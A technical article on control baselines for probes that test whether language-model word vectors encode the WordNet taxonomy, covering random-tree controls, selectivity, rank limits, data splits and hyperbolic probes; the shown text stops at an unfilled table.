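# Control baselines for probes of word taxonomies: random trees, permuted words and untrained models

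## What a taxonomy probe measures and why its score needs a control

A taxonomy arranges concepts by the relation "is a kind of". For example, an owl is a kind of bird, and a bird is a kind of animal. Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn from text without being given a taxonomy. They represent every word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers want to know whether the positions of those vectors follow the taxonomy. To find out, they usually train a probe, a small function that estimates some property from the vectors, while keeping the model fixed. A taxonomy probe estimates how far apart two concepts are in the taxonomy.

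A good score suggests that the taxonomy is present in the vectors, but doesn't prove it, because the probe was trained on many correct answers and may have learned the taxonomy from those. As control baselines, researchers run the same probe on a scrambled taxonomy or an untrained network and measure how far the score drops.

### WordNet as a tree

Most of this work takes its taxonomy from WordNet, a hand-built database of English that George Miller described in 1995. Its unit is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning, so each synset stands for one concept. *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, 2021) puts the whole database at about 117,000 synsets, and *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) counts 82,115 in the noun part. WordNet links each concept to its hypernyms,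 the more general concepts that include it. *Bird* and, further up, *animal* are both hypernyms of *owl*.

WordNet's noun graph is not quite a tree, because some concepts have more than one parent. *Dog*, for example, is under both *canine* and *domestic animal*, so a researcher who wants a tree has to cut one of those links. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, keep the parent that is deepest below the root and settle ties alphabetically, which leaves *dog* under *canine*. They then remove every concept that their word list cannot represent and attach each remaining concept to its nearest remaining ancestor. If *animal* is removed, *bird* becomes a child of *organism*, and the distance between them falls from two links to one. Tree distance therefore depends on the word list as well as on WordNet, and two papers that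 both report "WordNet distance" may be using different numbers for the same pair of concepts.

Words with several senses are the other nuisance. *Crane* is a bird and a machine, and the two sit in distant parts of the tree. For each word $\ell$ and synset $s$, Nava and Wyart compute the share of the word's recorded uses that belong to that synset:

$$\text{monosemy}(\ell, s) = \frac{\text{count}(\ell, s)}{\sum_{s'} \text{count}(\ell, s')}$$

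Each synset gets the word with the highest share, and synsets where no word clearly leads are dropped. This leaves 11,735 word-concept pairs from 17,566 candidate words. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, look words up by dictionary form and part of speech. This separates *to bark* from *the bark*, but does not by itself separate the bark of a dog from the bark of an oak. Aspillaga and colleagues take their words from example sentences in which annotators have marked the sense, which is probably the safest method when the model's vectors change with context.

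Nava and Wyart illustrate their theory with a small tree. *Organism* has two children, *plant* and *animal*. *Plant* has the children *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* has *bird* and *fish*. The tree distance between two concepts is the number of links on the path between them. The path from *flower* to *tree* goes through *plant*, so the distance is two. The path from *flower* to *bird* goes through *plant*, *organism* and *animal*, so the distance is four.

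| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| tree | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| bird | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| fish | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Hang *owl* below *bird* and it stands 1 from *bird*, 3 from *fish* and 5 from *flower*.

### The probe and its score

The vectors come from inside the model, where each layer computes a new vector for every word in a text. These vectors are the model's activations. Limisiewicz and Mareček probed BERT-large, a 2018 model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector, and trained separate probes on each layer. Models often split a rare word into pieces, each with its own vector. It is common to average these vectors, as *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) does. Nava and Wyart avoid the problem by using only words that Google's Gemma 2B model stores whole. They probe its unembedding vectors, which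 are fixed vectors the model uses to score each candidate for the next word.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, devised the distance probe for parse trees, which link the words of a single sentence by grammar. Limisiewicz and Mareček carried it over to WordNet. Write $h_i$ and $h_j$ for the vectors of two words and $B$ for a matrix that the researcher trains. The probe's distance is

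$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 = (B(h_i - h_j))^\top (B(h_i - h_j))$$

In words: subtract one vector from the other, apply the linear map, and take the squared length of the result. Training looks for the $B$ that brings these numbers closest to the tree distances $d_{ij}$, which means making the average absolute error $L(B)$ as small as possible:

$$L(B) = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Bigl| \lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert^2 - d_{ij} \Bigr|$$

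Here $n$ is the number of words in the sentence that supplies them. If the probe gives 3.1 for *flower* and *bird*, that pair adds 0.9 to the sum.

Hewitt reports in Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that squared distance worked considerably better in practice, but there is also a geometrical reason to use it. *Plant* is one link from *flower*, *tree* and *organism*, and those three are two links from one another. If plain distances had to match these link counts, *plant* would lie exactly midway between *flower* and *tree* and also midway between *flower* and *organism*, which would put *tree* and *organism* at the same point. Squared distances can match all the counts, because if the other three words each lie one unit from *plant*, in directions at right angles to each other, the squared distance between any two of them is 1 + 1 = 2.

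The depth probe works on one word at a time. It trains $B$ so that $\lVert Bh_i \rVert^2$ approximates the number of links between a concept and the root, which is 0 for *organism*, 1 for *animal* and 2 for *bird*. Its loss is also the absolute error.

The usual score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances. It replaces each distance with its rank and then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks, so a probe whose distances are all half as long as they should be gets the same score as one with the right lengths. Tied values share a rank, and tree distances have many ties. Suppose a probe gives 1.9 and 2.1 for the two sibling pairs in the table, and 3.8, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.2 for the other four pairs. No error exceeds 0.2 and no distant pair comes out closer than a sibling pair, yet the Spearman correlation is only 0.83, because the probe gives different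 distances to pairs that are tied in the tree. The highest score a probe can reach without reproducing the ties depends on how many distinct distances a tree has and how often each occurs, so scores on trees of different shapes are not directly comparable. Some authors use Pearson correlation on the raw values instead. *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for tree structure in how models reason through school mathematics problems, reports at best 0.29 for distance and 0.52 for depth.

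For WordNet, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained on nouns and verbs that occur together in English web sentences, and averaged the correlation over held-out sentences of 5 to 50 words. The plain distance probe reached 0.82 and the depth probe 0.89. Aspillaga and colleagues could not recover WordNet's structure with linear probes of this kind, and concluded that the relevant subspaces are not linear. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because ranking the distances among the few nouns of one sentence is much easier than rebuilding a piece of the graph link by link. More recent work leans towards the linear side, and Nava and Wyart cite Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, for linear maps that recover WordNet distances. However, a correlation of 0.82 can arise for several reasons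 other than the one the researcher hopes for.

### Where a high score can come from

What the researcher hopes for is structure in the vectors: the model has placed *bird* near *fish* and far from *flower*, along directions that a linear map can pick out. (Why it did so is a further matter. Nava and Wyart argue that the habit of related words to appear near one another in text is enough to produce the pattern.)

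The probe can also create the tree structure itself. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, a square matrix $B$ has 1,048,576 adjustable entries, which may be enough to arrange quite arbitrary points in a tree.

Another problem is that researchers often hold out word pairs but let the individual words appear in training. If the training pairs include *owl*–*bird* at distance 1 and *bird*–*fish* at distance 2, the held-out pair *owl*–*fish* at distance 3 tests little, because a probe that can identify each word can get the answer from the training pairs. Holding out sentences, as Limisiewicz and Mareček do, has the same weakness, since a common noun can appear on both sides of the split. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues that addressed this problem. They trained a small neural classifier to decide whether one word is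 a hypernym of another. They tested it on 576 pairs in two settings, one where the classifier had seen neither word before and one where it had seen the more specific word but not its hypernym. They warned that reusing words can inflate such scores, and concluded that BERT's vectors do not reflect hypernymy consistently.

Shared spelling is easier to overlook. *Catfish*, *swordfish* and *goldfish* are close together in WordNet, and all contain the letters *fish*. If a model splits each word so that *fish* is a separate piece, and the researcher averages the vectors of the pieces, the three words will have similar vectors even in a network that has learned nothing about animals. Probes do seem to use such cues. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict part-of-speech labels and noticed that a neural-network probe often labelled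 *Systems* in the company name *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural. They suspected that it had combined separate signs of plurality and of a proper name, which the simpler linear probe did less often. Nava and Wyart mostly avoid the spelling problem by using only words that Gemma stores whole, but this leaves them with a smaller vocabulary of more common words.

### Control tasks and selectivity

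Hewitt and Liang offered the first systematic way to measure the probe's own contribution. A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but its answers are random. Each word type (the word as a dictionary entry, as opposed to one occurrence of it) gets one random answer and keeps it throughout the corpus. In part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, for example, *dog* might get the tag for past-tense verbs in every sentence. The model's training can't have encoded these random answers in its vectors, so the probe can score above chance only by recognising words and memorising their answers.

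Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and learned 71.2% of the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural-network probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the real task, at 97.3%, but it also learned 92.8% of the random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the neural network, though its extra 0.1 points may well come from memorization.

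Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Probes on ELMo's first layer tag slightly better than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier work took this as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. With the same linear probe, however, the second layer has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may instead make it easier to tell which word is which. Other researchers have objected to selectivity as a measure, but most later controls start from the same subtraction.

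### Why a taxonomy needs controls of its own

Memorising words is an even greater worry for a taxonomy than for parts of speech. Unlike the tag of *run*, which depends on the sentence, the distance between *owl* and *fish* is fixed once the senses are settled. A probe that had memorised where each word belongs could therefore, in principle, give the right distance between any two words it has seen. Hewitt and Liang's method of assigning random answers is hard to copy here because a taxonomy assigns a distance to every pair of words, and these distances have to be consistent with one another.

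The 11,734 links in a tree over 11,735 concepts fix all of its roughly 69 million pairwise distances. The four-point condition is an exact test for whether a table of distances can come from a tree. Any four concepts can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances. The two largest sums must be equal for every set of four, which is almost never true of random numbers. In the example, *flower*–*tree* plus *bird*–*fish* makes 4, and the other two sums are both 8.

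Suppose a researcher ignored this and drew a random distance for every pair. Three words might get the distances 1, 1 and 9. The probe's distances are squared lengths, so the words would have to form a triangle with sides 1, 1 and 3, which is impossible. The probe would fail on this control whatever the vectors were like, and the low control score would inflate the selectivity. A fair control must be a task that some arrangement of vectors could solve. It should also share the regularities of a tree, because a probe may benefit from those alone. Limisiewicz and Mareček suspect that their probe benefited from one such regularity. If X is one link from Y and Y is one link from Z, then X and Z must be two links apart, in a random tree as well as in WordNet.

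For Hewitt and Liang's second control task, the real task is to find each word's parent in the parse tree of its sentence. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. A neural-network probe learned these rules slightly better than the real task (93.0% against 92.3%), so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang note that the control attachments don't form a tree. They don't need to, because the evaluation scores each word separately, but a control for a distance probe does need a tree.

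The control's random answers follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only for words in its training data. If the test contains only new words, the control score is at chance by construction, and subtracting it does not show how much the probe could memorise. For this reason, Limisiewicz and Mareček scored their random trees on the training data.

No single control covers all of this, and researchers have built several, each for a different question.

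- With a random tree, one finds out how well the probe can fit a tree that has nothing to do with the words.
- Leaf permutation, which keeps the shape of the real tree and reassigns the words at its ends, shows whether it matters which word sits where.
- The shuffled-vector baseline, which keeps the labelled tree and exchanges the vectors among its concepts, shows whether the match depends on each concept having its own vector or only on the overall spread of the set.
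- An untrained network of the same design gives the score that architecture and spelling can produce before any learning.
- Models trained on other data help to settle which part of the training the geometry needs.
- Random categories and shuffled parents test whether the right angles that some researchers find between concept directions, and read as a mark of hierarchy, turn up for arbitrary groupings as well.
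- A word split, which tests only on words absent from training, shows whether the probe has found a rule or remembered a list.

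## How well a distance probe can fit an arbitrary tree

A distance probe can match any tree, including a random one, up to a limit on the number of words that depends on how many dimensions the model's vectors have. With 1,024 dimensions, the limit is 1,025 words. Beyond the limit, the fit gets worse. Whether memorised distances still raise the reported score then depends on which words the researcher kept out of training.

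### One coordinate for each link

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, gave a short recipe for placing a tree in ordinary space so that squared distances equal tree distances. Put the root at the origin and give every link its own axis, at right angles to all the others. Then place each concept one unit from its parent, along the axis of the link that joins them. The position $f(v)$ of a concept $v$ is the sum of the unit vectors $u_e$ for the links $e$ on its path from the root:

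$$f(v) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{path}(\text{root},\, v)} u_e$$

If we subtract one concept's position from another's, the links that both paths share cancel. What remains is a 1 or a −1 for each link on the path between the two concepts and a 0 everywhere else. By Pythagoras, the squared length of that difference is the number of links on the path:

$$\lVert f(v) - f(w) \rVert^2 = d(v, w)$$

A tree of $N$ concepts has $N-1$ links, so it needs $N-1$ coordinates. The example tree from the previous section has seven concepts and six links. In the table, the first two coordinates stand for the links from *organism* to *plant* and to *animal*. The next two stand for the links from *plant* to its children, and the last two for the links from *animal* to its children. The right-hand column gives the positions after swapping *flower* and *bird*.

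| Concept | Original tree | *Flower* and *bird* swapped |
|---|---|---|
| organism | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| plant | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| animal | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| flower | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| tree | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| bird | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| fish | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

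In the original tree, *flower* minus *bird* is (1, −1, 1, 0, −1, 0). This vector has four non-zero entries, and the tree distance between the two words is also four.

Biologists use the same construction for evolutionary trees, whose links have unequal lengths. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016) gives a link of length $w$ a coordinate of $\sqrt{w}$ instead of 1. This is also useful for WordNet, where a researcher may drop a concept from the word list but still count the links that ran through it.

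No arrangement with these distances fits in fewer than $N-1$ dimensions, because any two sets of points with the same distances differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection, and so span the same number of dimensions. A sample of the tree's nodes likewise needs one dimension fewer than it has nodes, so the four leaves alone need three.

### From coordinates to a linear map

A probe has to reach these positions by applying one linear map to the model's word vectors. Whether it can depends on affine independence. The word vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$ are affinely independent if none of the $N-1$ differences $h_i - h_1$ (for $i = 2, \dots, N$) is a weighted sum of the rest. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ independent differences, and therefore at most $d+1$ affinely independent vectors.

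A linear map can send independent vectors to any targets at all. There is therefore a matrix $B$ with

$$B(h_i - h_1) = f(i) - f(1) \quad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, N$$

Subtracting the equation for word $j$ from the one for word $i$ gives $B(h_i - h_j) = f(i) - f(j)$. The squared length of this vector is the tree distance between the two words, so the probe has zero error on every pair. Its rank, the number of independent directions in its output, is $N-1$.

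The meaning of the words played no part in this. Suppose a model has learned nothing about plants and animals. It gives *organism* the zero vector and gives the other six words unit vectors at right angles, so that *flower* is exactly as far from *plant* as from *fish*. The matrix that fits the original tree simply has the target positions as its columns, in the order *plant*, *animal*, *flower*, *tree*, *bird*, *fish*:

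$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Exchanging the third and fifth columns gives a probe that fits the tree in which *flower* is an animal and *bird* is a plant. Both probes get all 21 distances right, so both have a Spearman correlation of 1.

A probe can also fit either tree with zero error on the training pairs if the model does know the taxonomy. If the model's vectors are exactly the positions in the middle column of the table, the identity matrix fits the original tree. To fit the swapped tree, the matrix has to stretch the single step from *plant* to *flower* into a path of three links, through *organism* and *animal*. This takes larger entries, so a penalty on large weights would count against the swapped tree.

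### More words than dimensions

When $N$ exceeds $d+1$, the word vectors are no longer independent, and the probe can't choose a place for each word separately. To count what it can still choose, write the probe's distance in terms of $M = B^\top B$:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 = (h_i - h_j)^\top M \,(h_i - h_j)$$

Only $M$ affects the distances. It is symmetric, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ free parameters. For BERT-large that is 524,800, about half the number of entries in $B$. The other half only rotates the output, and Limisiewicz and Mareček base their version of the probe on this. Each pair of words gives one linear equation for $M$, and $N$ words form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. The numbers of equations and unknowns are equal at $N = d+1$, and one more word then adds $d+1$ equations but no unknowns.

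Past this point no tree fits exactly, including the real one. In its ideal form, WordNet's geometry would need one dimension for every link, and no model has vectors that long. An imperfect score on the real taxonomy is therefore partly due to a lack of dimensions. A control needs to measure how much worse a random tree fits than the real one.

The training data often come in pieces small enough for a probe to fit each one perfectly. Limisiewicz and Mareček scored sentences of at most 50 words, and fitting any one of these needs no more than 49 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions. Orhan and colleagues trained on sets of 12 words, which need 11 dimensions. The constraint comes from using one matrix for all the pieces, and it can be severe. Limisiewicz and Mareček's ordinary distance probe reached a correlation of only 0.24 on random trees, even in the sentences it was trained on.

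In their largest experiment, Orhan and colleagues used 35,352 nouns from WordNet and a probe with 200 output dimensions. Their widest model, Llama 2 13B, has 5,120 numbers per vector, so the probe's matrix has 200 × 5,120 = 1,024,000 entries. Rotating the output doesn't change the distances, which removes 19,900 degrees of freedom and leaves about 1.0 million free parameters. The nouns form about 625 million pairs, or about 620 for every free parameter.

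That ratio doesn't rule out memorisation. If we treat the nouns as a complete tree, about 35,000 links determine all 625 million distances. There are $N^{N-2}$ trees on $N$ labelled points, so specifying one takes about 534,000 yes-or-no choices. A million real-valued parameters could hold that much information several times over.

The output space is also large enough for a rough copy of the tree. In 200 dimensions, an exact fit can cover at most 201 words, but an approximate fit can cover more. Coenen and colleagues describe a construction that gives each link a random direction instead of its own axis. In $k$ dimensions, the squared distance between two concepts $m$ links apart then averages $m$, with a standard deviation of $m\sqrt{2/k}$. (They give $\sqrt{m/2k}$, but their own argument, which sums $m$ random Gaussian vectors, leads to the larger figure.) With 200 dimensions, the typical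 error is a tenth of the tree distance, so the squared distance between two concepts four links apart is usually between 3.6 and 4.4.

A distance probe has trouble fitting an arbitrary tree mainly because its map is linear. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of 5,120 inputs, so the probe has only 5,120 weights per coordinate to position 35,352 words. If the vectors are unrelated to the tree, a least-squares fit to a fixed set of target positions captures on average $d/(N-1)$ of their variance, here about 14%. A distance probe may do somewhat better, because it can be fitted to whichever arrangement of the tree suits the vectors. With 5,000 words instead of 35,352, a full-rank probe could fit a random tree perfectly. A researcher who tests only a small part of WordNet, such as the mammals, therefore needs the random-tree control much more than one who tests all the nouns.

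Lowering a probe's rank can make it less able to fit arbitrary labels. When Hewitt and Liang cut their linear part-of-speech probe to rank 10, its accuracy on random tags fell by 7.2 points, to 64.0%, while its accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.2 points, to 97.0%. Dropout, the more popular remedy, switches off random inputs during training, but it didn't reliably improve the selectivity of their neural-network probes.

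The trade-off is less favourable for a taxonomy, because a real tree needs as many dimensions for an exact fit as a random tree of the same size. Limisiewicz and Mareček used training to determine how many of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions to keep. The probe kept 399 for distances in random trees and 263 for distances in WordNet, and they attribute the larger number to memorisation. A penalty that cut the WordNet probe to 92 dimensions lowered its correlation from 0.805 to 0.792, and with 52 dimensions the correlation was 0.737. For depth the probe kept 19 dimensions, and *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* is mistaken in reporting that roughly twenty were enough for distance too.

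Orhan and colleagues also trained probes with two output dimensions, to draw the results, and found that these placed the largest categories well but not the exact links. A score from a low-rank probe may therefore reflect only a few broad groups. That would still be real information about the model, though much less than a taxonomy.

### Holding out pairs, words or branches

So far this section has covered how well a probe fits the distances it was trained on. Researchers normally report the score on data the probe has not seen, and they can choose those data in several ways.

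In a pair split, every word appears in training, and only the test pairs are new. If a researcher holds out a fifth of the 625 million pairs at random, each noun still appears in about 28,000 training pairs, which help to fix its position in a 200-dimensional space. The held-out distances add almost no information to the training distances. A probe trained on a random tree therefore scores nearly as well on the test pairs as on the training pairs, so the control's test score measures memorisation.

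Very small samples are an exception. If a probe is trained on the seven-word tree with the *flower*–*bird* distance held out, at full rank it can fit the other 20 distances exactly while assigning the missing pair any squared distance between 2 and 6. The correct value is 4, but the training data don't require it.

*H-Probes* avoids the problem by reshuffling its arbitrary labels for each tree. A label that is the root in one tree may be a leaf in the next, so there is no fixed position to memorise. This method doesn't work for a taxonomy, because an owl is a bird in every sentence.

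When the test words are held out of training, a probe trained on a random tree scores at chance on them, so selectivity (the real tree's score minus the random tree's) almost equals the real tree's score. Orhan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 for Llama 2 13B on held-out nouns, and selectivity would also be about 0.41, whether the probe could memorise all of its training set or none of it. Measuring how much the probe can memorise requires scoring a random tree on its own training words. That score should be compared with the real tree's score on its training words, because comparing it with the held-out score would mix the effect of the tree with the effect of the split.

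The case for word splits comes from work on detecting hypernyms. In 2015, Omer Levy and colleagues examined classifiers that took two word vectors and predicted whether one word was a hypernym of the other. They found that the classifiers often did not use the relation between the two words. After training on pairs such as *dog*–*animal* and *cat*–*animal*, a classifier had learned that *animal* tends to be a right answer and accepted it for words unrelated to animals. Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation. Classifiers that were given only the candidate hypernym did almost as well as those given both words.

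Those experiments used the static word vectors of the time, but the concern still applies to newer models. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained linear probes on current models and reversed the test pairs, so that "animal relates to dog" became "dog relates to animal" and the correct label changed. A probe that detects the relation should do equally well in both orders. The results favoured hypernymy, which the paper takes as a sign that models represent the direction of the relation in a biased way. A probe that had partly learned which words are typical hypernyms might produce a similar pattern.

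A distance probe can't make this particular error, because the distance from *dog* to *animal* is the same as the distance back, but it can take a similar shortcut. General concepts tend to be closer to the other words in a tree. In the seven-word tree, *organism* is on average 1.7 links from the other words and *flower* is 2.7. If the probe has already seen one word in a test pair, it can make a fair guess at the distance without using the other word. Orhan and colleagues prevent this by scoring only pairs in which both words are new.

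What counts as a new word also matters. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to recognise WordNet categories from the output vectors of Pythia-160M, a small research model. Its main split treats each entry in the model's vocabulary as a separate item, so *dog* can be in the training set while *Dog*, or *dog* with a space in front, is in the test set. The paper repeats the analysis with all forms of a word kept in the same set. Compound nouns need similar care, because *hunting dog* is not really new to a probe trained on *dog*.

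Even if no word is in both the training and test sets, close relatives of the test words remain in training. Orhan and colleagues did this deliberately. To measure how well the model represents each category, they searched for a split that put 20% of every category's members in the test set. A probe tested on *sparrow* has therefore been trained on most of the other birds. If the vector for *sparrow* resembles the vector for *robin*, the probe can put it where it put *robin*. A good score then shows that the model gives similar vectors to similar words. That is a real finding, but the larger layout, in which birds are nearer to fish than to flowers, may still come from the training distances.

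Holding out a whole branch is the stricter test. For example, *bird* and everything below it can be removed from training to see whether the probe still arranges the birds correctly. *RankAlign* (2025), which trains language models to give consistent answers about word relations, uses a similar split. Its hypernym data have only 44 different hypernyms, and one split reserves ten of them for testing, including *vehicle*, *jewelry* and *musical instrument*. Another split allows no shared words between training and test pairs, on either side of the relation. The pairs form a connected network, so separating it this way means discarding the pairs that link the two parts. The default split has 3,000 training and 1,000 test pairs, and the split without shared words has 2,676 and 419.

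For a distance probe, however, a branch split may be too strict. Suppose again that a model's vectors are exactly the ideal positions in the table, and that a probe starts from a matrix close to zero and trains on every word except *fish*. The training pairs differ along only five of the six axes, so plain gradient descent leaves the weights for the sixth at their starting values, close to zero. The probe therefore places *fish* on top of *animal*. Every distance from *fish* is one link too short, but these distances are still in the correct order.

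If we leave *animal*, *bird* and *fish* out of training together, the probe learns nothing about their three axes and maps all three words to the same point as *organism*. The probe fails even though the model represents the taxonomy exactly, so a low score on a branch split is weak evidence against taxonomic geometry. A high score would be impressive, but it would also mean that different branches reuse the same directions, as they might if the model had a general direction for "more specific".

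### Probes in hyperbolic space

The limits on rank above all assume Euclidean space. Some researchers prefer hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. Two points that are each 5 units from the centre, in directions at right angles, are 7.1 units apart in Euclidean space. In hyperbolic space with the standard curvature of −1, they are 9.3 units apart, nearly the 10 units of the path through the centre. Similarly, the path between two branches of a tree has to go back through a common ancestor.

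Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, built a distance probe on this idea. A matrix $P$ first reduces the word's vector to 64 numbers. A fixed function, the exponential map, then bends the result into the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1:

$$p_i = \exp_0(P h_i) = \tanh(\lVert P h_i \rVert)\, \frac{P h_i}{\lVert P h_i \rVert}$$

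A further matrix, which they describe as theoretically redundant, keeps training stable. The probe then matches squared hyperbolic distances to tree distances.

Rank does little to limit what a hyperbolic probe can memorise. Rik Sarkar showed in 2011 that the hyperbolic plane can hold any tree with arbitrarily little distortion, provided that the links are long enough. If up to $d$ words have linearly independent vectors, a matrix with just two rows can send them to any points in a flat plane, and the exponential map can carry those to any points in the hyperbolic plane. A hyperbolic probe of rank 2 can therefore come close to any tree on these words, up to a common scale, while a Euclidean probe needs one dimension per link for an exact fit. Training may not find that matrix, because the points of a large tree crowd near the edge of the ball, where small rounding errors matter. Even so,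 the Euclidean limits don't prevent a hyperbolic probe from memorising a tree, so a control score from a Euclidean probe can't replace one from a hyperbolic probe.

Chen and colleagues checked for this danger in probes of parse trees. Their main control was a set of ELMo vectors computed without any context, from which no probe should be able to recover a sentence's grammar. They also added a recurrent layer (a GRU) to the probes, which processes the sentence word by word and can learn some grammar by itself. The table gives the percentage of parse-tree links that each probe recovered when they trained it for distance and depth together.

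| Vectors and probe | Euclidean | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo without context | 20.1 | 19.3 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| ELMo without context, with recurrent layer | 68.4 | 74.1 |
| BERT-base, layer 7, with recurrent layer | 79.3 | 86.8 |

Without the recurrent layer, the hyperbolic probe does better on BERT but no better on the control, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from fitting trees that the vectors don't encode. With the layer, both probes recover most of the links even from vectors that contain no grammar, and the hyperbolic probe recovers more, so the control does detect extra capacity when it is present.

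The same control would be much weaker evidence for a taxonomy, though. Vectors computed without context can't contain the parse tree of a particular sentence, but they do identify the word, which is enough for a probe to memorise the word's fixed place in WordNet. A hyperbolic probe for WordNet should therefore also be trained on a random tree and scored on the same words it was trained on.

One way to avoid the problem of probe capacity is to measure distances without training a probe. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how tree-like the distances between a prompt's tokens are at each layer, in models not trained in hyperbolic space. The usual measure of this kind, Gromov hyperbolicity, is based on the gap between the two largest sums in the four-point condition. Without labels or training, nothing can be memorised, but the result also doesn't show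 whether the tree matches WordNet. Random vectors are a problem here too, because independent random vectors in thousands of dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. Points at equal distances satisfy the four-point condition perfectly, since they fit a tree shaped like a star, with one point at the tip of each branch.

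## Random trees with matched depth and branching

The score on a random tree depends on the tree's shape as well as on the probe. Trees over the same words can be deep with few branches at each node or shallow with many, and most ways of drawing one at random produce a shape very different from WordNet's. If the control tree is harder to fit just because of its shape, the control score is too low and the model looks better than it is.

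### Drawing a tree at random

The simplest option is to make every tree on the same words equally likely. The usual tool is a Prüfer sequence, a list of $N-2$ labels that encodes a tree on $N$ labelled nodes. Number the words of the example tree 1 *organism*, 2 *plant*, 3 *animal*, 4 *flower*, 5 *tree*, 6 *bird* and 7 *fish*. Then:

1. Draw five numbers between 1 and 7, allowing repeats. Suppose they are 4, 2, 4, 7, 1.
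2. Take the smallest number that does not appear in the list, here 3, and link it to the first number in the list, here 4. *Animal* is now next to *flower*.
3. Set word 3 aside, delete the first entry of the list, and repeat step 2 with what remains. This links *tree* to *plant*, *plant* to *flower*, *flower* to *fish*, and *bird* to *organism*.
4. When the list is empty, link the last two words, here *organism* and *fish*.
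5. Keep *organism* as the root, or draw a new one.

There are $7^5 = 16{,}807$ such lists, and each gives a different tree, so every tree is equally likely. This method preserves only the number of words in the taxonomy.

A random recursive tree is built from the root down. The root comes first, the other words follow in random order, and each word in turn gets a parent picked at random from the words before it. If the order matches the numbering above, *plant* must go under *organism*. In one possible result, *animal*, *flower* and *bird* also go under *organism*, *tree* goes under *animal*, and *fish* goes under *flower*. This method, too, preserves only the number of words.

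Adding the words in random order matters because a word's expected depth depends on its place in that order. The word in place $i$ has an expected depth of $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{i-1}$, which is 1 for the second word and 2.45 for the seventh. If a researcher adds the words of a sentence from left to right, depth in the "random" tree becomes partly predictable from position in the sentence. BERT encodes position almost perfectly, so a probe could do well on this control without memorising anything.

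Shuffling a tree's Prüfer sequence also produces a new tree with the same branching. Each word appears in the sequence one time fewer than it has links, so reordering the sequence doesn't change any word's number of links. The real example tree has the sequence 2, 2, 1, 3, 3. Reordering it as 2, 1, 2, 3, 3 puts *tree* and *plant* under *organism*, *flower* and *animal* under *plant*, and *bird* and *fish* under *animal*. Each word keeps its number of children, but the tree is one level deeper.

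### Matching levels and children

To keep the levels as well, a researcher can rebuild the tree from the top:

1. Record each concept's level (its number of links from the root) and its number of children.
2. Starting with the root, list the open places on the next level. A concept with three children contributes three places.
3. Shuffle the concepts that belong on the next level and assign them to the open places.
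4. Do the same for each level below.

The number of places always matches the number of concepts to fill them, because the children of one level are exactly the concepts of the next. Every concept keeps its level and its number of children, and only its ancestry changes. For example, *plant* still has two children, but they may be *flower* and *bird*.

The table shows how many of the 21 word pairs lie at each distance in the trees drawn above. It also includes a star, in which every other word is a child of *organism*. Uniform and recursive drawing can both produce a star, though rarely. The last column gives the Spearman correlation of a probe that orders pairs at different distances correctly but breaks all the ties, as a trained probe normally does.

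| Tree | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | Mean | Score with ties broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
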